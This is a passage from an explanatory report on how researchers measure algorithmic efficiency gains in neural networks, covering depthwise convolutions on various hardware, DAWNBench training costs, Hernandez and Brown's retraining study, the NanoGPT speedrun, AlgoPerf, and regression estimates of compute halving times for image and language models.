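| Medium, depthwise | 82 | 6.16 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 36.59 |
| Large, standard | 1,710 | 4.27 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 48.19 |
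| Large, depthwise | 104 | 8.03 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 47.29 |

The depthwise networks used 11 to 16 times fewer mult-adds but took about twice as long on the Jetson. On the desktop graphics processor they were two to three times faster, which Nottebaum and colleagues attribute to its faster memory. But in batches of 200 images, the depthwise networks processed 17 to 24% fewer images per second on a graphics processor.

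These networks are artificial. They have no pointwise convolutions, and the depthwise versions have twice as many layers and more channels. Nottebaum and colleagues also did not measure accuracy. The results therefore show how inefficiently hardware can run depthwise convolutions, but not how much time the swap saves in a useful network.

In a more realistic test, Nottebaum and colleagues timed MobileNetV2's block against the block used in LowFormer's narrower layers, which replaces the first pointwise convolution and the depthwise convolution with one standard convolution. LowFormer's block always needed more mult-adds but was often faster. It was slower mainly in layers with at least 256 channels and a grid of at least 56 × 56 positions.

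Qin and colleagues expect depthwise convolutions to run efficiently on ordinary processors, where arithmetic usually limits speed, and inefficiently on accelerators (chips built for neural networks). The Raspberry Pi results do not fit this well, because two of the three depthwise networks were slower there. Their extra layers and channels may have moved more data. The roofline model also does not account for how well the software uses the chip.

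MobileNetV4 had to run well on both kinds of hardware. Qin and colleagues placed standard convolutions near its input, where they add accuracy and slow down only chips with limited arithmetic. The smallest version takes 2.4 milliseconds on the ordinary processor of a Pixel 6 phone. On the accelerator of a Pixel 8, they timed two larger networks from their searches, with 6.2 and 6.9 billion mult-adds. The first took 2.68 milliseconds and the second 2.69, so 11% more arithmetic barely changed the running time.

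Lavin measured how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity whole networks use. On an Nvidia A5000 graphics processor, with 16-bit numbers and batches of 128 images, EfficientNet reached 5 to 8% of the peak rate and ConvNeXt reached up to 35%. A network that runs at 7% of the peak must do a fifth as much arithmetic as one that runs at 35% to finish in the same time. EfficientNet saved less arithmetic than that, so ConvNeXt was faster at equal accuracy.

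ConvNeXt and EfficientNet both use depthwise convolutions, but EfficientNet's move more data because it applies them where its blocks have many channels, while ConvNeXt applies them where its blocks have few. EfficientNet's early pointwise convolutions also have few channels and therefore low arithmetic intensity.

### Better software saves time and energy

A program can avoid much of the data movement by running the depthwise and pointwise steps together, a technique called fusion. The intermediate results can then stay on the chip instead of going to main memory and back.

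Qararyah, Azhar and colleagues (2024), in *Fusing Depthwise and Pointwise Convolutions for Efficient Inference on GPUs*, tested fusion on three graphics processors. Their fused layers ran up to 3.7 times faster than the same layers in cuDNN, Nvidia's standard software for neural networks. Their complete networks ran up to 1.8 times faster than the same networks in TVM, a program that optimises networks for particular chips, and used up to two-thirds less energy per image.

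The networks did not change, and fusion sometimes requires extra arithmetic because parts of an image overlap, so an operation count would not show this energy saving. Energy estimates based only on operation counts, such as the one by Meiner and colleagues for MobileNetV2, should therefore be treated with caution.

Lavin combined fusion with a new network, ConvFirst, which reached 47 to 55% of the A5000's peak rate. It ran about four times as fast as ConvNeXt at equal accuracy, but that speedup combines the effects of the network and the software. Chollet was therefore right that software for depthwise convolutions had room to improve, although these experiments did not include Xception.

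### The price of training: DAWNBench

DAWNBench was a contest run by a Stanford University research group. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* defines training cost as the price of renting public cloud machines to train a classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The official results, in Stanford DAWN's *imagenet training*, include these entries:

| Date | Network | Hardware | Hours | Cost | Cost per hour |
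|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | 4 Nvidia M60s | 322.7 | $2,323.39 | $7.2 |
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | 8 Nvidia K80s | 244.0 | $1,112.64 | $4.6 |
| March 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU | 12.4 | $82.07 | $6.6 |
| April 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU | 8.9 | $58.53 | $6.6 |
| April 2018 | AmoebaNet-D | Google Cloud TPU | 7.5 | $49.30 | $6.6 |
| September 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU | 2.7 | $12.60 | $4.6 |
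| March 2020 | ResNet-50 | Alibaba Cloud machine | 0.4 | $7.43 | $20.6 |

The often-cited 184-fold fall is measured from the first row to the $12.60 entry. Hernandez and Brown date that entry to September 2017, but the official table gives September 2018, 11 months after the first entries. The Stanford group submitted both October 2017 entries, and the fall from the cheaper one is only 88-fold.

Cheaper rental explains little of the 184-fold fall. The hourly price fell by a factor of 1.6 and the training time by a factor of 118. But the time reflects faster chips, better software, better training methods and the choice of network all at once. (A TPU is a chip that Google designed for neural networks.)

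The $12.60 result used ResNet-50, a smaller member of the same family as ResNet-152, rather than a new architecture. Part of the saving therefore came from choosing a network no larger than the target required. Between March and September 2018, the cost of training ResNet-50 on a Cloud TPU fell by a factor of 6.5. The lower hourly price accounts for a factor of 1.4 and the shorter training time for a factor of 4.5. Since the table lists the same network and type of hardware, the shorter time must come mainly from software and training methods.

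In *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, Petrik (2018) reports that among the April 2018 entries, ResNet-50 cost 1.19 times as much to train as AmoebaNet-D, an architecture designed by computer search, on the same hardware. Updating Google's TensorFlow software to the next version had made ResNet-50 train 1.4 times faster, so the software update helped more than the new architecture.

Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a similar accuracy, but it took about four years and involved newer networks. Dividing the 184-fold fall in cost by 10 would therefore not give the contribution of hardware and prices.

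The prices are also less exact than they look. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), an account by the contestant fast.ai, gives a cost of $25 and notes that the official results did not use fast.ai's actual cost. The official table lists what appears to be the same run at $72.40.

In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) ran several entries five times each. One ResNet-50 entry reached the required accuracy in only three of its five runs, and the published cost of a successful run leaves out such failures. They also found that some leading entries used the chips' fastest arithmetic units up to ten times less than they could have, so costs could have fallen much further without any change to the networks.

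### The price of running language models

For language models, prices have fallen quickly too, including the 280-fold fall in two years that the AI Index reported for performance at the level of GPT-3.5. This is the relevant figure for a customer, who saves the same amount whatever the reason. To estimate progress in algorithms, researchers have to remove the other causes:

fall in price = fall in the cost of computation × fall in the computation needed × fall in sellers' profit margins

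Suppose the price of reaching a certain test score falls by a factor of 6 in a year, while computation becomes 1.5 times cheaper and competition halves the seller's margin (price divided by cost). The computation needed has then fallen by a factor of 6 / (1.5 × 2) = 2. A researcher who corrected only for cheaper hardware would report a factor of 4.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes a second 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues. They used the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed score fell on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of hardware improvements, it fell about 3.2-fold per year, halving about every seven months.

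Using open-weight models should also reduce the effect of changing profit margins, because many companies can offer the same model and competition tends to keep its price close to the cost of running it. But a host can still sell at a loss to attract customers or charge more when computing capacity is scarce.

The 3.2-fold figure also reflects much more than architecture. Better training data, distillation or longer training can let a smaller model reach the same score, and better software can run the same model at lower cost. Some of these changes make a model cheaper to run but more expensive to train. Prices alone therefore cannot show how much a component such as the depthwise convolution contributes.

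Tadepalli also cautions that the estimate rests on a small number of models over a short period. Combining it with three estimates based on training compute, Tadepalli estimates a gain of about 2.5-fold per year, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 7.5. This uncertainty strongly affects the results of Tadepalli's model of whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more computing hardware or human researchers. Progress accelerates in this way in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

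## Retraining old and new networks to the same accuracy

Researchers can train old and new networks to the same accuracy and count the operations each needs, which leaves out the effects of cheaper chips and better software. Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI did this for image classifiers from 2012 to 2019.

Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They measured it as 79.1% top-5 on ImageNet. For most networks they took public implementations with the suggested settings, trained for 90 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and recorded how many epochs each network needed to match AlexNet. The compute needed is

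training compute = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

Every network saw the same 1.28 million images per epoch, so that number cancels in a comparison. AlexNet uses 0.77 billion mult-adds per image and took 90 epochs, while EfficientNet-B0 uses 0.39 billion and took 4. The saving is (0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4), or 44. In a companion post, OpenAI gives the dates of the networks that held the record:

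| Network | Date | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per image | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | June 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | May 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

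A factor below 1 means an increase. GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it still took less compute to train.

The 44-fold fall in compute gives an average halving time of 16 months, but the records came unevenly. None of the tested networks set a record for 31 months after GoogLeNet, and then MobileNet and ShuffleNet both did within three months. ResNet-50, from 2015, needed almost twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach this target, although it is more accurate when fully trained.

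### How much comes from depthwise convolutions

Every record from 2017 on belongs to a network with depthwise convolutions. Yet most of MobileNet's 11-fold gain over AlexNet came from needing 8.2 times fewer epochs, and only a factor of 1.35 came from doing less arithmetic per image. The layer does not explain the shorter training, because several networks with standard convolutions needed about as few epochs:

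| Network | Depthwise convolutions | Epochs needed | Mult-adds per image (billions) | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | no | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7× |
| ResNet-50 | no | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2× |
| ResNet-18 | no | 15 | 1.70 | 2.7× |
| GoogLeNet | no | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | yes | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| MobileNetV2 | yes | 16 | 0.33 | 13× |
| ShuffleNet V2 | yes | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-B0 | yes | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

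With GoogLeNet as the baseline instead, MobileNet's whole 2.6-fold advantage came from doing less arithmetic per image. It needed 3.5 times fewer mult-adds per image than GoogLeNet, but more epochs.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of depthwise separable convolutions, because the networks also differ in depth, width and other components. Hernandez and Brown did not train a MobileNet with standard convolutions to the same target, which would have isolated it. Howard and colleagues built such a network, which uses 4.87 billion mult-adds per image. If it needed 8 epochs to reach the target, like GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, it would take roughly 1.8 times less compute to train than AlexNet, and switching to depthwise separable convolutions would reduce the compute by roughly another factor of 6.2.

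On those assumptions, the layer accounts for most of MobileNet's gain, even though the gain appears mainly in the column for epochs. The rest of MobileNet's design lets it train in few epochs but would require a lot of compute with standard convolutions, which the layer avoids. The factor of 6.2 is probably too high, though, because a MobileNet with standard convolutions is much larger than this target requires, and a smaller one could have reached 79.1% with less compute.

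### Sensitivity to training settings

The epoch counts depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much the computer changes the parameters at each step. A common schedule divides the learning rate by 10 every 30 epochs. With a schedule like this, many networks in Hernandez and Brown's tests reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly 31 epochs, right after the first cut. The researchers therefore lowered the rate gradually for all networks except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 and hardly changed the final accuracy. If MobileNet had needed 31 epochs instead of 11, its gain over AlexNet would have been 3.9-fold instead of 11-fold.

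AlexNet's epoch count is also somewhat arbitrary. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 points. If its training had stopped at 62 epochs, the overall gain would have been 30-fold. The method counts the slow last stage of AlexNet's training but only the fast early stage of the other networks' training, which favours the newer networks.

Choosing a suitable network size also reduces the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 with EfficientNet's compound scaling rule, adding no new components, and the smaller network needed 2.1 times less compute than the original to match AlexNet. ResNet-50 never held the record for least compute, so the overall 44-fold gain cannot simply be divided by this factor. Still, the factor is larger than the 1.8-fold gain from ShuffleNet V2 to EfficientNet-B0.

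That last step also involved a change in training. Hernandez and Brown got EfficientNet's epoch counts from Mingxing Tan, one of its designers, instead of training the network themselves. Tan also ran an extra experiment for them with a shorter warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. EfficientNet's four-epoch result therefore reflects its designers' training methods as well as its architecture.

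Some other choices probably worked against the newer networks. In Hernandez and Brown's runs, MobileNetV2 reached a final top-1 accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 72.0% in its original paper, and ShuffleNet reached 64.6%, compared with 67.6%. Better settings might have brought them to the target sooner. The target is below the 83.0% that AlexNet's designers published, though Hernandez and Brown could not determine whether the two figures come from the same kind of test.

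### Other targets and tasks

For the tenfold fall at ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9% top-5, which ended with EfficientNet-B1, Hernandez and Brown give a halving time of 17 months.

These two figures are inconsistent, because a tenfold fall in four years means a halving time of about 14 months, not 17. According to the paper, EfficientNet-B1 needed 71 epochs. It uses 0.70 billion mult-adds per image, while ResNet-50 uses 3.86 billion and usually trains for 90 epochs. The reduction in training compute is therefore (3.86 × 90) / (0.70 × 71), or about sevenfold. A sevenfold fall in four years gives a halving time of about 17 months, so that figure is probably right and the factor of 10 too high.

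For translation, Hernandez and Brown relied on published compute estimates and on learning curves from the Transformer's designers, without retraining anything. The base Transformer matched seq2seq, a recurrent translation model from 2014, about 20% of the way through its training. The gain on English-French is

4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) = 61

in three years. The big Transformer matched Google's GNMT after 68% of its training, which gives a ninefold gain in one year. The halving times are 6 and 4 months, much shorter than for images. But each rests on two systems, and the newer one is the Transformer, an unusually successful design. OpenAI's list also describes the 2014 system as an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions the researchers combined. Part of the 61-fold saving comes from replacing several networks with one.

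The gains came even faster in games. AlphaZero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, needed one-eighth of the compute its predecessor had used a year earlier, and OpenAI reduced the compute for its Dota 2 program fivefold in two months. Hernandez and Brown regard these cases as different because in each one a single group improved its own recent system. OpenAI also had to adapt its first Dota program to changes in the game during ten months of training.

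They also looked briefly at inference. Five years after AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times fewer operations per image, which means the operations needed halved every 15 months. That version must be smaller than the ShuffleNet in the training comparison, which uses only 5.5 times fewer operations per image. The smallest network is therefore not always the one that takes the least compute to train.

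### Explaining the 44-fold gain

Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain to sparsity, batch normalisation, residual connections, architecture search and better scaling. A layer is sparse if it connects each output channel to only some of the input channels. Depthwise convolutions are sparse in this sense, although Hernandez and Brown do not name them. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network for each batch of images to keep them in a steady range. Its inventors reported that it let a network reach Inception's accuracy with 14 times fewer operations.

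The researchers attribute at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain to sparsity, because GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration. ShuffleNet V2's gain was 25-fold, which leaves a factor of 5.8 for batch normalisation and residual connections. The researchers attribute EfficientNet's further 1.8-fold gain to architecture search.

This division is weak evidence. Sparsity normally saves arithmetic, yet GoogLeNet did more arithmetic per image than AlexNet and saved compute only because it trained for fewer epochs. Hernandez and Brown ran few ablations and mostly relied on what the original papers emphasised. They acknowledge that researchers have an incentive to stress what is new in their work, and that the gains may not combine in a simple way. When they tried removing batch normalisation from ShuffleNet, the network did not learn at all, so they could not measure how much batch normalisation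 contributed.

### Whether 44 is too low

Hernandez and Brown think the 44-fold figure understates progress in image classification, mainly because the measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods. Scaling up an older system to match AlexNet might have taken a vast amount of compute. They suggest that the algorithmic progress behind a new capability may amount to a factor of 100 or more, but they argue this from analogy and did not measure it.

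Details of the experiment may also make the measured savings too low. Designers usually tune networks for final accuracy, and the newer ones would have had a larger advantage if they had been tuned to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly. The AlexNet implementation started from better initial parameters than the original, which probably helped it. Finally, the count excludes savings from less precise arithmetic and from software that uses chips better, which would lower the cost of training but are not improvements to an architecture.

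The count also omits the compute used to develop a network. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, and a computer search for a better architecture can use far more compute than that run. They note that some inventions reduce the compute used in development, because they make networks easier to train and so reduce the number of failed attempts.

In a more speculative calculation, the researchers multiplied the 25-fold gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest AI training runs since 2012. They concluded that the "effective compute" of those runs had grown 7.5 million-fold. This assumes that the gain from small image classifiers also applies to very large systems for games and language. They considered 25-fold a low estimate for such systems, mainly because translation had progressed faster.

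### Choosing the target

Erdil and Besiroglu criticise this method because progress looks faster when the target accuracy is higher.

Smaller experiments support the general point. *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture* (Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher, 2024) compares ordinary convolutional networks with Bayesian ones, which also represent uncertainty about their parameters. Each network's measured efficiency fell as training went on and varied with the rule for stopping training. The efficiency gap between the two kinds was wider on the harder of two image datasets.

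Hernandez and Brown had worried about this problem themselves and were surprised that their two ImageNet targets gave such similar halving times, 16 and 17 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that 16 months is within their own statistical estimate of 4 to 25 months.

The agreement between the two targets offers limited reassurance. Each target was set by the old network in its comparison, AlexNet in one and ResNet-50 in the other, so neither measurement covers the case that worries Erdil and Besiroglu most, in which the old network cannot reach the target. The measurements are also not independent, because both end with an EfficientNet.

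### Old networks with new training methods

Newer training methods can make an old network much more accurate. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) left the ResNet-50 architecture unchanged and looked for the best way to train it. Among other changes, they blended pairs of training images, altered the loss function, which measures the network's errors, and used a different optimiser, the rule for updating the network's parameters.

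| Training of ResNet-50 | Epochs | Training image size (pixels) | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 90 | 224 | 76.1% |
| New, short | 100 | 160 | 78.1% |
| New, medium | 300 | 224 | 79.8% |
| New, long | 600 | 224 | 80.4% |

The short version trains on smaller images, so it needs about half as many operations per image. In total, it uses about 43% fewer operations than the standard training and still gains 2 points. The compute-equivalent gain from the training method is therefore at least 1.8, with no change to the network. The long version gains 4.3 points but uses 6.7 times as much compute as the standard training.

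Retraining also shrinks EfficientNet's advantage over ResNet-50 in mult-adds, from about tenfold with the original training to about fourfold. With the long version of the new training, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 both reached 80.4% accuracy, and EfficientNet-B2 uses 1.0 billion mult-adds.

The fourfold estimate is probably too low, because Wightman and colleagues designed the training procedure for ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B0 did not improve with it, reaching 77.0% compared with 77.1% originally. Wightman later found settings that suited EfficientNet-B0 better, and *MobileNet Baselines* reports that they raised its accuracy from an original 76.7% to 78.6% without extra data.

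The same post describes an even larger gain for the first MobileNet, from 70.9% to 75.4%. This is a real improvement for a phone, since the network takes no more computation to run. But the training took 3,600 epochs, 40 times as many as Hernandez and Brown used, so the gain required much more computation during training.

Retraining can also change which design is more accurate. In Google's original versions, MobileNetV2 was 0.9 points more accurate than the first MobileNet. When the MobileNetV4 team retrained both, the older network was more accurate, at 74.0% against 73.4%. MobileNetV2 still uses half as many mult-adds, but part of its original advantage seems to have come from training.

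Giving two networks the same training does not settle the matter. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a Transformer for images with about as many parameters. They developed the best 300-epoch training they could find for each and then tried both methods on both networks:

| Training tuned for | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| DeiT-S | 79.2% | 80.4% |

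Each network is more accurate than the other when both use its training method. The fairest comparison trains each network with its best method, and here DeiT-S leads by half a percentage point. Chance can produce much of a gap that size. When Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a hundred times with different random seeds, its accuracy ranged from 79.5% to almost 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

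### The NanoGPT speedrun

OpenAI's list of ImageNet records ends with EfficientNet in 2019. A public contest for language models, the NanoGPT speedrun, has since produced a much longer series of records. Contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, on eight H100 graphics processors. The fastest run to reach a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) on web text not used in training wins. Contestants can change the architecture, the optimiser and the software.

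METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. The record fell to 81.2 seconds in May 2026, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026).

Progress was uneven here too. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed there until July. It then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds within three months.

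A 31-fold speedup in 22 months means that training time halved about every four and a half months. This rate overstates how fast the field invented better methods, because contestants began with an old design and could adopt years of published research at once. METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and new inventions by 1.6. The new inventions include Muon, an optimiser that developers of much larger models later adopted.

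In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and estimates that efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.6 per year for models of this size trained on the same data. That is a halving time of about 17 months, close to the figure for ImageNet. The estimate assumes that the contest's starting point represents the methods of 2019.

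Gundlach also used AI models to estimate how many operations each record-setting run needed. Nearly all the speedup came from fewer operations, and better use of the hardware contributed a factor of only 1.1. The software was already highly optimised at the start, which left less room for such gains than in DAWNBench. Architecture was the largest category of improvement, but Gundlach had an AI model assign each record to a single category, even if the record combined several changes.

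Gundlach compared training curves for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and found similar gains, only slightly larger for the small model. This is some evidence against the concern that the contest rewards tricks that work only for small models.

A related comparison of dollar costs gives a much faster rate of progress. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that training the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training a model with a slightly higher average score on 22 tests now costs about $73. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of this 600-fold fall. Gundlach estimates that the price of a unit of computation fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024, which leaves a factor of roughly 55 that comes from better data, better methods and better use of the chips.

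### Contests that keep the network fixed

The AlgoPerf competition separates training methods from architecture by fixing the network and hardware for each task and letting contestants change only the training algorithm. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports the results of the first round, which had eight main tasks. The winning optimiser, Distributed Shampoo, trained networks about 28% faster on average than a well-tuned standard method. This figure is approximate because it treats failed runs as having reached the target just as time ran out. Only one of the 18 entries reliably trained ResNet-50 to its target within the time limit.

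The gain is small compared with those from *ResNet strikes back* or the speedrun, partly because the baseline was already strong. This suggests that changing only the optimiser does not produce savings of tenfold or more when both optimisers are carefully tuned.

The choice of target can change which entry ranks first. In a newer round, described in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 entries on nine tasks and then made the targets easier. With targets 12% easier, Muon rose from sixth place to first. The effect of an easier target also varied widely between tasks. Making the target 10% easier reduced the time a standard optimiser needed by about 95% for predicting clicks on advertisements, but by only about 25% for language modelling.

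The ranking of optimisers also depended on how their settings were tuned. Muon was faster on average than the standard optimiser, NAdamW, when the researchers chose the best settings for each task separately, but NAdamW was slightly ahead when they used one group of settings for all nine tasks. This supports Wightman and colleagues' finding that uniform training can favour one method over another.

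### The cost of finding improvements

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to search for faster training methods. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a version of the speedrun that measures training steps instead of time and mainly allows changes to the optimiser and its settings. Two agents did about 10,000 runs, using around 14,000 GPU hours, and reduced the number of steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

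*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that agents cut training time by 4.6%, from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds, in a small image contest that requires 96% accuracy. They did this without changing the network. One attempt missed the target with 95.956%, and the final version passed with 96.008%. Contestants gain nothing from exceeding a fixed target, so they have reason to cut any training that would raise accuracy above it.

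Human improvements to the speedrun have become expensive too. In a later analysis, METR (2026) very roughly estimates that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. The speedrun's record times exclude these development costs, as does Hernandez and Brown's count.

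## Statistical estimates across published models

Researchers can also estimate the pace of progress without training any networks, by using regression to fit one formula to published results. For each network, they need its score, publication date and training compute. They estimate how much extra compute raises the score by comparing networks from the same year that used different amounts of compute, and how much newer methods raise it by comparing networks from different years that used similar amounts.

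Suppose the fitted score rises by 2 points with each doubling of compute, and by 3 points with each year at fixed compute. A year of better methods then raises the score as much as 1.5 doublings of compute, so the compute needed for a fixed score halves every 12 / 1.5 = 8 months. This rate includes all improvements over time, including those in training methods and data preparation as well as architecture.

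### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, a retitled version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, extended a dataset of 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet. Leaving out a term for random error, their fitted formula is

top-1 accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

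C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used (4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and 1.28 million images). The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either compute or data keeps accuracy low.

For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, so the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. Erdil and Besiroglu put its real accuracy at about 63%. For a 2015 network with the same compute and data, the formula gives 68.8%. From 2012 to 2015, C rises by 0.477, as much as a 22-fold increase in compute would have raised it in 2012.

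The halving time follows from the two coefficients in C:

ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months

Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months, the average from refitting the formula to many random resamplings of the data. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. It is lopsided, so a few very long estimates can pull the average above 8 months. They also describe the rate as a 101% expansion of effective compute per year. That percentage is a logarithmic growth rate, so effective compute grows each year by a factor of e^1.01, or about 2.7, rather than doubling.

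The yearly coefficient for data is small, and its interval of −0.036 to 0.089 includes zero. The study therefore found no clear evidence that newer methods learned more from the same number of images.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much of the improvement between two particular networks came from algorithms. The coefficients cannot answer this directly, because the benefit of better methods depends on how much compute a network already has. Suppose an old network reaches 60% accuracy. New methods alone would raise it to 70%, more compute alone would raise it to 72%, and both together would raise it to 78%. The credit then depends on which change comes first:

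| Order | Gain from methods | Gain from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, then compute | 10 points | 8 points |
| Compute, then methods | 6 points | 12 points |
| Average | 8 points | 10 points |

The averages are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint gain among those who produced it. In this example, methods get 44% of the credit and compute gets 56%. With data as a third factor, there are six orders to average.

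Erdil and Besiroglu obtained these shares for some well-known networks. BiT-L is a very large ResNet that Google trained on many more images than ImageNet contains.

| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none added |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |

Algorithms accounted for between 25% and 71% of the gain across all the pairs examined. Their share is smaller for later networks. Because the formula gives algorithms the same yearly effect throughout, this share can fall only if compute and data grew faster, so the decline is not evidence that algorithms improved more slowly.

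### What the data leave out

Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks designed by automated search because they expected these to respond differently to extra compute. This rules out EfficientNet and MobileNetV3. The rule does not exclude Xception, the first two MobileNets or ShuffleNet, but they took at most three of the top models from each paper. This selection probably favours the larger versions over the small ones that made these designs useful on phones.

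The regression also measures training compute, whereas designers of mobile networks mainly wanted to reduce the arithmetic for each image.

Leaving out EfficientNet may not change the estimated pace much. In OpenAI's retraining experiments, the 44-fold gain up to EfficientNet implies a halving time of about 15 months, and so does the 25-fold gain up to ShuffleNet V2. But the regression has no term for depthwise convolutions, so its estimate combines their effect with that of every other change since 2012.

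The researchers also excluded new implementations of old networks, partly because these might benefit from better software. The dataset therefore has no entry for a ResNet-50 with modern training. When a new architecture appears together with an improved training method, the regression attributes the gains from both to the year of publication.

### How the target changes the rate

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that the measured pace varies about tenfold between easy and hard targets comes from the same formula. It predicts these halving times:

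| Target top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

Most of the difference comes from the last row, because of the formula's data term. With AlexNet's 1.28 million images and the methods of 2012, σ(D) is 0.856, so no amount of compute could raise accuracy above 85.6%. Near such a ceiling, a small improvement in the use of data greatly reduces the compute needed. These are predictions from the fitted formula, which Erdil and Besiroglu warn may not hold far outside the range of their data.

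They suggest that Hernandez and Brown found a slower pace, a halving time of 16 months, partly because AlexNet's accuracy is a low target. But their own table shows a halving time of just under 8 months at AlexNet's level, so most of the gap must have another cause.

Software may affect some of the compute estimates. When a paper did not give enough detail to count operations, the researchers estimated compute from training time, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. Better software shortens training, which lowers the estimate even if the number of operations is unchanged.

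### Language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models published between 2012 and 2023. They collected more than 400 models and had enough information to use 231 of them. They then kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more. They measured performance by perplexity on three standard text datasets, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank.

Their formula predicts a model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

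loss = A / (p × N)^α + B / (q × D)^β

Here p and q measure how efficiently a model uses parameters and data, and both grow exponentially with the publication date. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D FLOPs, so savings in parameters and data multiply. If the parameters needed for a fixed loss halve every 24 months and the data every 12 months, the compute needed halves every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula. They judged each by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. In the first version of the study, the preferred formula gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In the conference version, they report 6.1 months for the preferred formula and 7.5 months across all the main variants, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. In both versions, they summarise the result as about 8 months.

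The study's best-known figure is a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues obtained it by extending the estimated rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, although their data begin in 2012. Small changes in the halving time alter this total enormously:

| Halving time | Total gain over nine years |
|---|---|
| 6.1 months | 210,000× |
| 7.5 months | 22,000× |
| 8.4 months | 7,400× |
| 22.5 months | 28× |

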